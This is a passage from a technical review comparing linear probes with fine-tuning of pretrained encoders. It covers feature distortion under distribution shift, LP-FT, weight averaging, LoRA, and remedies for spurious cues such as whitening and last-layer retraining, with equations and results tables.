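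Schiffer and colleagues saw a large benefit from continuing CytoNet's pretraining for ten passes on unlabelled images of a brain that was not in the original pretraining data. A probe trained only on labels from other brains then scored 0.47 on the new brain, up from 0.25. With all of the new brain's own labels, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.72. The unlabelled images could therefore replace many labels but added little when all the labels were available. The result comes from a single brain, and the method suits cases where the images to classify are already available and only the labels are missing.

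### Language-model activations

Linear probes on language models usually take activations as input, the internal vectors a model computes for each token of a text. *Beyond Token Scale* compares ways of transforming these activations before probing them, with 1 to 256 labelled documents per class. It uses sparse autoencoders, which convert an activation vector into a much longer one whose entries are mostly zero, so that each entry might correspond to one recognisable concept. A vector with 4,096 entries from one layer of Qwen3.5-9B becomes one with 65,536, of which about 128 are nonzero for an average input.

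Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct the activations of single tokens, so many of their entries track wording and formatting. Cross-Chunk, one of the alternatives in *Beyond Token Scale*, takes the average activations of a passage and learns to predict those of a neighbouring passage. Two passages from the same document usually share a subject but not their exact words, so this favours entries that track the subject. In a test of matching passages from the same document that had few words in common, Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level method. It also led in the paper's tests of classification transfer, which cover few labels and unfamiliar domains.

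Cross-Chunk computes its entries from the average activations, so the entries cannot contain information that the averages lack. It can only make the information easier for a linear probe to use, or reduce the number of labels the probe needs. The same training might make accuracy level off at a lower value on tasks that depend on wording, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, because the wording of a passage helps little in predicting the next one.

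Token-level autoencoders do not have that limit, because they convert each token before averaging. Suppose an activation is 1 for the first token of a text and −1 for the second. Its average is 0, the same as for a text where both are 0. If the autoencoder first sets negative values to zero, the averages are 0.5 and 0, and a probe can distinguish the texts. The two kinds of autoencoder therefore differ in when averaging happens as well as in training objective, and a comparison between them varies both.

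Training on 256 documents per class is not enough to reveal the error floor of a probe on the raw activations. In a two-class task, that gives 512 labels for 4,096 features, and having five times as many labels as features would take about 20,000. Uddin and colleagues' sentiment probe, on a smaller language model with 1,024 features, still gained 1.5 points between 2,048 and 8,192 labels. A plateau after a few hundred labels on a larger model's activations may therefore not be the error floor.

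## When fine-tuning loses accuracy under distribution shift

With enough labels, fine-tuning usually beats a linear probe on test data that resemble the training data. Under distribution shift, for example when a model trained on sketches has to classify photographs, the linear probe can be more accurate. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) measured this reversal on ten datasets and explained it with a network simple enough to analyse exactly.

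### Why features change in some directions and not others

In their model, the encoder is a matrix $B$ that turns $D$ input coordinates into $d$ features $Bx$. A vector of weights $v$, called the head, turns the features into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. A probe trains only $v$. Fine-tuning trains $v$ and $B$ together, starting from the pretrained $B$ and usually from a random head. Let $r_i = v^\top Bx_i - y_i$ be the error on training example $i$. The gradients of the total squared error are

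$$\nabla_B = 2\,v\Big(\sum_i r_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top}, \qquad \nabla_v = 2\,B\sum_i r_i x_i .$$

The gradient on $B$ is an outer product of the head with a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $\nabla_B u = 0$, and the features $Bu$ never change. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features in the directions that the training inputs span but not in perpendicular directions, while the new head applies to both. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

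Fine-tuning can lose accuracy even in a model with two input coordinates and one feature. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$ and pretraining found the feature weights $B = (b_1, b_2) = (1, 1)$, so a head weight of $v = 1$ gives the correct output for every input. Every training input lies along the first axis, say at $(1, 0)$ with label 1. Fitting a probe means solving $v \cdot 1 = 1$, which gives $v = 1$, so the probe is also correct at $(0, 1)$, which is outside the training data.

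Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ until $v b_1 = 1$. Only the first column of $B$ moves, so $b_2$ stays at 1 and the prediction at $(0, 1)$ is simply the new $v$. With very small steps, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ change at the same rate, $-4 r v b_1$, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value. That determines where training ends:

| Starting head | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
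| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (from a probe) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| −2 | −1.82 | −0.55 | 1 | −1.82 |

The correct answer is 1 in both places. All four models fit the training data perfectly, but the last one gets the sign wrong on the unseen axis. Neither the training data nor a similar test set could reveal this error.

The same argument works with many features. Fine-tuning doesn't change the features outside the span of the training inputs, so correct predictions there require a head close to the ideal one, $v_\star$. A random head starts far from $v_\star$. Because the head and feature updates are coupled, moving the head that far also changes the features of the training inputs, which makes the model wrong inside the span. So at every point during fine-tuning, the model is wrong in at least one of the two regions.

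Kumar and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the squared error $L_{\text{shift}}$ on shifted data. They assume that the label is exactly linear in some ideal features, that the pretrained features are within a distance $\epsilon$ of these, and that the training inputs leave more than $d$ directions uncovered. Then, throughout fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shift}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt d}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\; \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

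Here $w_\star$ holds the true weights on the inputs. The factor $\sigma_{\min}$ is positive if the shifted inputs vary in every direction, and $\cos\theta$ is positive if every combination of the features depends partly on uncovered directions. The bound depends on the starting head through $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. It holds at every step, so stopping early cannot avoid it. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's.

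The bound is loose, however. With 100 perfect features and every other quantity equal to 1, it guarantees only that the error is at least 0.0006, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.025, it guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore shows that fine-tuning can lose to a probe, but experiments are needed to measure by how much. The theory also covers test data from the training distribution. If the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning can correct them there and ends with a lower error than the probe.

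### The ten-dataset comparison

Kumar and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. They used a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and a CLIP ResNet-50 for DomainNet, which contains the same objects in several artistic styles. The other encoders were ResNet-50s pretrained with MoCo, a contrastive method. They chose all settings using data from the training distribution. In the table, LP-FT stands for linear probing followed by fine-tuning, their proposed remedy.

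| Training data and shifted test data | Encoder | Fine-tuning | Probe | LP-FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, then a near-replica (CIFAR-10.1) | MoCo | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, then STL photographs | MoCo | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Living-17, then unseen subtypes of the same animals | MoCo | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Entity-30, then unseen subtypes of the same things | MoCo | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
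| North American satellite images, then African and European | MoCo | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| DomainNet sketches, then photographs, paintings and clip art | CLIP | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet, then four variants (average) | CLIP | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Average of all ten shifted tests | | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

On test data from the training distribution, fine-tuning was more accurate than the probe (85.1% against 82.9%), but on shifted data it was 7 points less accurate. Almost all of that gap comes from CLIP. The probe was more accurate by an average of 12.9 points across the five shifted tests with CLIP, and by 0.9 points across the five with MoCo. Excluding the two tests that closely replicate the training data, the differences are 16.6 points for CLIP and 3.6 for MoCo. The gap was widest on DomainNet, which is also the only dataset where fine-tuning did worse on data from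 the training distribution (84.5% against 89.4%). DomainNet has only about 20,000 training images, so some of the loss there may be ordinary overfitting.

The theory assumes good features and a large shift, and fine-tuning did better than the probe when either was missing. On CIFAR-10.1, which its creators collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10, fine-tuning won by almost 10 points. It also won on ImageNetV2, a replica of ImageNet's test set, by 71.5% to 69.7%. To test feature quality, Kumar and colleagues swapped the Living-17 encoder for an older MoCo model that scored 10% lower on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then won on Living-17's shifted test data by 71% to 66%.

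Choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted data itself, which a real user couldn't do, raised fine-tuning's accuracy only to 61.3%, against 67.1% for a probe tuned the same way. This agrees with the prediction that early stopping doesn't solve the problem, although fine-tuning did overtake the probe on the satellite images. A weaker check of the mechanism measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on Living-17. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. This 13% difference modestly supports an explanation based on uneven change. In the linear model, inputs outside the training span would not move at all, but such a clean separation was unlikely here because photographs of brown bears share most of their content with photographs of black bears.

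### Training the probe first

If a bad starting head causes the distortion, a good one should prevent it. LP-FT trains a probe on the frozen features, then fine-tunes the whole network from the probe's weights. The first row of the table above shows this case in the small example, where fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove the same for any number of perfect features, because the probe already fits every label and all gradients are zero. But fine-tuning is unnecessary in that case, and they have no matching guarantee for imperfect features.

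The experiments are stronger evidence. LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than linear probing or fine-tuning alone on each. On Living-17, it changed the features about a twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. But it scored slightly lower than linear probing on shifted Entity-30, within the margin of error, and lower than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar satellite images (51.8% against 56.5%).

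Part of LP-FT's advantage on ImageNet could come from the learning rate. Kumar and colleagues searched rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for the second stage of LP-FT and from 0.0001 to 0.001 for plain fine-tuning. They did not find the comparison very sensitive to this choice. But Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, trained the same size of CLIP transformer at two rates a factor of ten apart. Accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted images. Researchers who choose a rate using only familiar data can't see a difference like that.

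Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, add a second reason why LP-FT preserves features. They approximate the network by its first-order response to small weight changes. If $W$ is the head's weight matrix and $\delta_i$ is the difference between example $i$'s label and the predicted probabilities, the features of an input $x$ change by

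$$\Delta z(x) = \eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\, W^\top \delta_i ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K$ describes how a weight update for $x_i$ affects the features of $x$. A trained probe makes $\delta_i$ smaller, which is the explanation of Kumar and colleagues. It also makes $W$ much larger, because logistic loss keeps rewarding higher confidence. The feature change grows in proportion to $W$, but its effect on the output, $W\Delta z$, grows with the square. A head 26 times as large can therefore produce the same change in output from a feature change 1/26 as big.

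On two small language tasks, probing raised the size of the head from 0.95 to 24.8 and from 0.78 to 31.0. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. At equal head size, LP-FT still changed the features less than plain fine-tuning, so the accuracy of the starting head also seems to matter. The large head also makes the model more overconfident. On one of the tasks, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 points with LP-FT and 53 with plain fine-tuning. Dividing all outputs by one constant, fitted on validation data, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points without affecting accuracy.

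LP-FT should work less well when the task needs a feature that the encoder lacks. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study labels that are the sum of $m+1$ features, each a linear function with its negative values set to zero. Pretraining has found $m$ of them, and a probe on those $m$ compensates for the missing one by giving them too much weight. For perpendicular features of length 1 and standard Gaussian inputs, their formulas imply that each gets a weight of $1 + 1/(m - 1 + \pi)$, or 1.045 for $m = 20$, instead of 1. To learn the last feature, the network has to bring these weights back down, and the pretrained features also change while the head readjusts.

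In Boursier and Flammarion's simulation with 20 known features, 500 input coordinates and 4,000 labels, LP-FT did well at first but then deteriorated, ending with about as much distortion as plain fine-tuning. Giving the encoder a much lower learning rate than the head almost eliminated the distortion. They prove that, in the limit where the head learns infinitely faster than the encoder, a number of labels proportional to the input dimension is enough to find the new feature, however many features the network already has. The proof assumes that pretraining found the old features exactly and that the input dimension is at least of the order of $m^2$. The simulation shows damaged features and overfitting, but its test inputs come from the training distribution, so any loss under shift is inferred from those results.

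### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

A random head can't be the whole explanation for the losses. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which is already accurate, and still lost accuracy on shifted images. Their remedy is applied after training. If $\theta_0$ holds all the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned one, they use

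$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original. For a large CLIP encoder trained on ImageNet, the accuracies were:

| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Zero-shot and probe, averaged | 83.7% | 75.9% |
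| Zero-shot and fine-tuned, averaged | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Both averages use $\alpha = 0.5$. Averaging all the weights beat the fine-tuned model by 8.3 points under shift and did slightly better on ImageNet. Choosing the best $\alpha$ on the shifted tests would have raised accuracy under shift only from 76.9% to 77.4%.

A linear probe differs from the zero-shot classifier only in its head, so averaging their weights is the same as averaging their outputs. The average works because the two models make different mistakes and tend to be more confident when they are right. Under shift, the zero-shot classifier has the wider margin between its top two classes and usually decides the prediction when the models disagree, whereas on ImageNet the probe does. Averaging the weights of two whole networks normally produces a useless model. It apparently works here because fine-tuning stays close enough to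 its starting point that every mixture on the straight line between the two sets of weights remains accurate, but Wortsman and colleagues leave the reason open.

The method needs a usable model at $\alpha = 0$, such as CLIP's zero-shot classifier, so an encoder without a classifier is not enough. Averaging can help even when the zero-shot model is poor. On satellite images and wildlife photographs, the zero-shot classifier scored below 30%, but averaging still improved on the fine-tuned model under shift by 3.5 and 6.2 points, respectively.

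### Whether the gap persists

In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues repeated much of this comparison with CLIP's ViT-B/16, the encoder that Kumar and colleagues used for ImageNet. They also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trained about a tenth as many weights as full fine-tuning. For DomainNet, they trained on each of four image styles, tested on the other three, and averaged the scores. The iWildCam task is to identify the species in wildlife-camera photographs, and its shifted test uses cameras in new places.

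| Method | DomainNet, shifted | iWildCam, familiar | iWildCam, shifted | ImageNet | ImageNet, four shifted tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 70.1 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| Linear probe | 62.4 | 31.6 | 24.7 | 77.0 | 56.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 46.5 | 36.4 | 83.7 | 56.5 |
| LP-FT | 60.0 | 47.4 | 31.8 | – | – |
| LoRA | 69.0 | 49.7 | 35.9 | 83.7 | 59.9 |
| Average of five fine-tuned models | 65.0 | 46.8 | 37.6 | 84.4 | 60.0 |

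(iWildCam scores are macro-F1 on a scale to 100, the others accuracy in percent.)

Kumar and colleagues found a 10-point lead for the probe on the same four shifted ImageNet tests, but here the two methods tie. The probe's accuracy is similar in both studies, at 58.1% and 56.5%, while fine-tuning rose from 48.1% to 56.5%. Since both studies used the same encoder, much of the original gap must have come from the fine-tuning recipe. The results on individual tests differ in a way that fits the theory. The probe leads by 5 points on artistic renditions and by 6 on photographs selected because an older network misclassified them. Fine-tuning leads by 7.5 on the near-replica ImageNetV2 and by 3 on sketches.

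On iWildCam, fine-tuning beats the probe by 12 points even at the new sites. CLIP's zero-shot score of 12.7 suggests that its features suit the task badly, and adapting them helps at both the training sites and the new ones. Fine-tuning also beats the probe with encoders other than CLIP. When one pretrained on ImageNet-21k was trained on DomainNet photographs, fine-tuning scored 55.1% on the other styles, compared with 49.0% for the probe.

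LP-FT did not help CLIP in these tests. On DomainNet it was 1.5 points worse than plain fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the probe's head is a poor starting point for other styles, since it scores 8 points below the zero-shot classifier on the same features. With a DINO encoder, which has no zero-shot classifier, LP-FT beat the probe by 12 points when trained on photographs and by 6 when trained on sketches.

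How much accuracy an encoder can lose through fine-tuning depends on its pretraining. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, trained models on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet and tested them on the other seven. Every model had already learned to classify ImageNet, so none started with a random head. For a transformer pretrained on ImageNet alone, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the other versions by 1.3 points, probing by 0.7, LP-FT by 2.3 and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones by 3.6. For a CLIP-style model pretrained on two billion captioned images, fine-tuning caused severe losses in accuracy, and probing was the best method. That model was the most accurate on shifted images before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on the smaller datasets it was less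 accurate than models with far less pretraining.

The effect of fine-tuning also varies among encoders for brain recordings. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), fine-tuning did worse than a frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. It lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average, but raised CBraMod's in 19 of 25. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion but doesn't test LP-FT or any other remedy, so a poor fine-tuning recipe for EEGPT remains a possible cause.

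LoRA looks like the better default for CLIP. In the table above, it matches full fine-tuning on familiar ImageNet images and beats both full fine-tuning and the probe on the shifted ones and on DomainNet. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at the same four learning rates, in 80 runs on satellite images and pet photographs. LoRA generally kept much more of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. Some of this advantage may come from LoRA changing the encoder less at the same learning rate. Tomihari and Sato show that, in their approximation, LoRA's updates to the features are those of full fine-tuning multiplied by a constant. On one task, the part of the model's response that comes from these updates was about 600 times smaller with LoRA.

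LoRA can also be riskier than full fine-tuning. *When Adaptation Hurts* (2026) adapts MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and measures the change in Dice score, an overlap measure from 0 to 1, relative to the unadapted model. On the most strongly shifted datasets, standard LoRA lowered the score by 0.176, LoRA restricted to the encoder by 0.043 and full fine-tuning by 0.018. Standard LoRA had the largest gains on familiar and mildly shifted data, so testing only on those data would have favoured the method whose score fell most under strong shift.

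## Spurious cues in frozen features and in fine-tuned encoders

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If most photographs of cows show grass, a classifier can do well by recognising grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. A core feature, such as the animal's shape, predicts the label both on grass and on the beach. Relying on a spurious cue leads to errors under distribution shift, but ordinary test data usually contain the same cue, so average accuracy can hide the problem.

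Waterbirds is a standard test in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds in images that combine photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. The other 240 form two groups, of 184 and 56. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. On this mix of images, a classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time but have a worst-group accuracy of zero. One that failed on every image in the smallest group and on no others would still average 98.8%.

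Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the usual way. Average accuracy was 98.1%, with groups weighted as in the training data, but worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. The gap was wider on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where average accuracy was 95.3% and worst-group accuracy was 46.9%. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, the spurious cue is gender, and only 1% of the images show blond men.

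### Why a probe favours cues with large variance

A frozen encoder's features describe backgrounds as well as objects, so a probe trained on them can still rely on spurious cues. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a linear probe on the frozen features of an ImageNet ResNet-50, using 45,000 photographs in nine broad classes. It scored 92% on objects against a black background but 86% on objects with randomly chosen backgrounds. The features contained enough information to recognise many of the objects that the probe got wrong when the background was misleading.

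Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace part of this behaviour to the penalty on the probe's weights. As before, let $\mu_k$ be the variance of the features along the eigenvector $v_k$. If the probe has weights $w$, direction $k$ makes its score vary with a standard deviation of $|a_k|$, where $a_k = \sqrt{\mu_k}\,w^\top v_k$. The L2 penalty is then

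$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sum_k (w^\top v_k)^2 = \sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{\mu_k}.$$

Under an L2 penalty, a probe needs smaller weights to influence the score along directions with large variance. If a background cue has variance 25 and a core feature has variance 1, the cue can have the same influence with one-fifth the weight, and so with a penalty 25 times smaller. The penalty therefore biases the probe towards the cue even when the core feature predicts the label better.

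The preference remains when the penalty is tiny, provided that a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly. In that case, logistic regression converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier as the penalty goes to zero. This classifier minimises the same sum, $\lVert w\rVert^2$, while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, so it has the same preference. Unpenalised gradient descent also converges in direction to this classifier.

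Whitening removes the preference by rotating the features onto the eigenvectors and dividing each rotated feature by its standard deviation. Every direction then has variance 1, and the penalty becomes $\sum_k a_k^2$. Standardising each feature separately is not enough, because correlated features can still combine into directions of large variance.

Holstege and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with 1,000 training examples. The cue agreed with the label in 90% of them and had five times the scale of the core feature, and the other features were noise. The ordinary probe relied more on the cue and used the noise features to fit the examples where the cue was wrong. When the cue no longer predicted the label, the probe's accuracy fell as noise features were added. With whitening, worst-group accuracy was almost perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and much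 higher than the ordinary probe's when there were more.

For the case with more noise features than examples, they also prove what the whitened maximum-margin probe converges to. Let the core feature and the cue, before the cue's extra scale, each have variance $\sigma^2$ around values of $+1$ and $-1$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between cue and label in training, and $\zeta = 1+\sigma^2$. Per unit of each feature, the contributions to the score are

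$$\text{core: } \frac{\zeta-\rho^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2}, \qquad \text{cue: } \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2}.$$

The cue's extra scale cancels out. With their settings of $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the core feature contributes 0.97 and the cue 0.02.

Plain whitening fails when the numbers of features and examples are about equal. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening inflates them until the probe can use them to fit the labels. If there are $\psi$ noise features per example, their theorem implies that these directions add noise with variance $\tau^2/(\psi-1)$ to the score of a new example, where $\tau^2$ is about 0.0097 in their settings. At $\psi = 2$ the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is small next to the core contribution of 0.97. At $\psi = 1.01$ the standard deviation is 0.99, and the probe would misclassify about one example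 in six. The error of unpenalised least squares peaks for the same reason. Holstege and colleagues avoid the failure by adjusting the estimated eigenvalues before dividing by them.

On real data, they fine-tuned encoders on biased training sets and then fitted new probes to the same data. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and 23.6 over standardised ones, so standardising was about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no clear difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and the cue is a negation word such as "never". The encoders had already learned from the biased labels, so the gain on an off-the-shelf encoder could be different.

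Whitening relies on the assumption that the high-variance directions are the spurious ones. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for MultiNLI, where negation can be relevant to the answer. When the high-variance directions carry core features instead, as is often the case when alignment is good, a penalised probe can learn from few labels because it favours those directions, and whitening removes that advantage.

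Whitening also can't help with cues that a probe uses only because they predict the training labels. When the classes overlap, whitening doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalised logistic regression, so this probe still gives weight to any cue that adds information about those labels.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Changing the probe's training data is a more direct remedy. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tune a network on the biased data as usual, discard its final linear layer and freeze the rest. They then fit a new logistic regression on a smaller set in which all groups are equally common. In that set the background no longer predicts the bird, so using it does not improve the probe's fit.

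The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Group DRO is a competing method that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group, and it needs a group label for every training example. CivilComments is a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, and the spurious cue is whether a comment mentions a demographic group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Standard fine-tuning | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
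| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

Average accuracy falls because the averages use the training mix, in which the cue is usually right.

The balanced set can be small. CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men, so a set with four equal groups has 728 images, compared with 162,770 for training. Because 728 is fewer than the encoder's 2,048 features, Kirichenko and colleagues use an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and average the weights from ten balanced draws. More than 728 images need labels, however, because finding the 182 blond men means recording hair colour and gender for almost 20,000 portraits.

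Holstege and colleagues used far fewer images on Waterbirds. Their validation set had the same bias as the training data, and its smallest group had only 13 images, so each balanced draw had at most 52. Whitening still improved worst-group accuracy, which suggests that it can help with few labels when the cue has a large variance.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that networks trained on biased data often learn the core features well but give them too little weight. In one experiment, they removed all the Waterbirds training images in which the background conflicted with the bird, so the background predicted the bird perfectly. The fine-tuned network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94.0% on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

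Much of that knowledge of birds probably came from ImageNet. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a balanced probe to a ResNet-50 not trained on Waterbirds, and the probe reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Results on Waterbirds therefore show that biased fine-tuning can leave existing core features intact, but they provide little evidence about whether it can teach new ones.

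Kirichenko and colleagues ran a clearer test, without pretraining. They trained small networks from random weights on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below, such as a coat or a dress. The label depended on the lower picture, and the digit was the spurious cue. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a balanced probe classified the lower picture almost as accurately as a network trained without the cue.

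When the digit always matched the label, the result depended on the pictures. Probes on control networks trained only on the digits separated coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy and cars from trucks with 61.4%, although these networks had never seen clothes or vehicles. The networks trained on whole images with a perfect cue did about as well as the control on both tasks, so they had apparently learned little about the lower pictures beyond what training on digits provides. A network may therefore learn the core features if the cue has a few exceptions, but may not if it has none.

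Izmailov and colleagues used the same kind of probe to find out what specialised training methods improve. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% in their runs, against 68.8% for standard fine-tuning. After they retrained the last layer of both models, group DRO had 90.0% and standard fine-tuning had 91.1%. No specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any of their six datasets. These methods mostly improved the weighting of the features rather than the features themselves.

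The benefit of last-layer retraining seems to depend on group balance in the held-out data. Earlier studies had found that retraining helped even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested two possible explanations: that features differ between training and held-out images, and that gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin classifier. The evidence supported neither. Retraining did not beat standard training when the two sets had the same group balance, but it helped a great deal when the held-out set was better balanced.

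Some methods obtain that balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct class. A further factor balances the classes. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $p = 0.10$ counts 30 times as much as one with $p = 0.95$. A network that relies on the background gives the correct class a low probability when a bird is on the wrong background, so the weights favour the small groups. Hill and colleagues attribute the method's success mainly to this effect. However, mislabelled examples also have low probabilities, so the formula gives them large weights along with the genuine exceptions to the cue.

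Retraining the last layer can only reweight the features it receives. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet ResNet-50 rely less on texture, using a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed. On test images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, the original network predicted the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the retrained layer and to 60.3% with the retrained network.

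Medical images have also given weaker results. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining can improve accuracy on the worst group in medical data but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious cues. Izmailov and colleagues saw little gain on chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the cue is the drain that doctors insert to treat it. They suggest that the network already weighted its features correctly. Retraining would also help little if the features held too little information about the lung.

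The missing information may still exist at an earlier layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) argues that the last layer does not hold everything useful under distribution shift. Probes on earlier layers, trained without any data from the shifted distribution, often did about as well as last-layer probes trained with such data.

### How labels bring cues into the encoder

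Fine-tuning rewards any feature that predicts the training labels, and features that predict them less well can fade. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse when this happens. In their model, the label is a core signal plus noise of variance $\eta_c^2$, which includes labelling mistakes. In training, the cue equals the label plus noise of variance $\eta_s^2$. At test time the cue is noise alone. The best predictor for the training data combines the two in the shares

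$$\text{core: } \alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}, \qquad \text{cue: } 1-\alpha.$$

An unpenalised probe with access to both features and unlimited labels would also arrive at these shares. But a probe leaves the two features separate, so retraining on balanced data can still recover the core one, whereas fine-tuning can blend them inside the encoder.

The effect is clearest when the encoder has only one feature. After training, that feature is $\alpha$ times the core signal plus $1-\alpha$ times the cue, and a new probe can only rescale the mixture. For a core signal with variance 1, the squared error after retraining exceeds the lowest possible error by

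$$\frac{\eta_c^4}{\eta_s^2+\eta_c^4}.$$

If the core noise is 0.01 and the cue noise is 0.1, the excess is 0.001. If the core noise is 0.1 and the cue noise is 0.01, the excess is 0.5, so the encoder has lost half of the signal. An encoder with more features can do better, but Ye and colleagues prove that the error after retraining can still be many times the optimum when the core noise is much larger than the cue noise.

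They tested the prediction on Waterbirds by flipping up to 10% of the training labels while keeping the background wrong for 5% of the training examples. The frozen features in this comparison are principal components of the pretrained encoder's outputs. The combined encoder takes half of its features from these components and half from a second, fine-tuned copy of the network. They fitted the final classifier on balanced data in every case.

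| Labels flipped | Fine-tuned | Frozen | Half frozen, half fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| 2% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| 8% | 88.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
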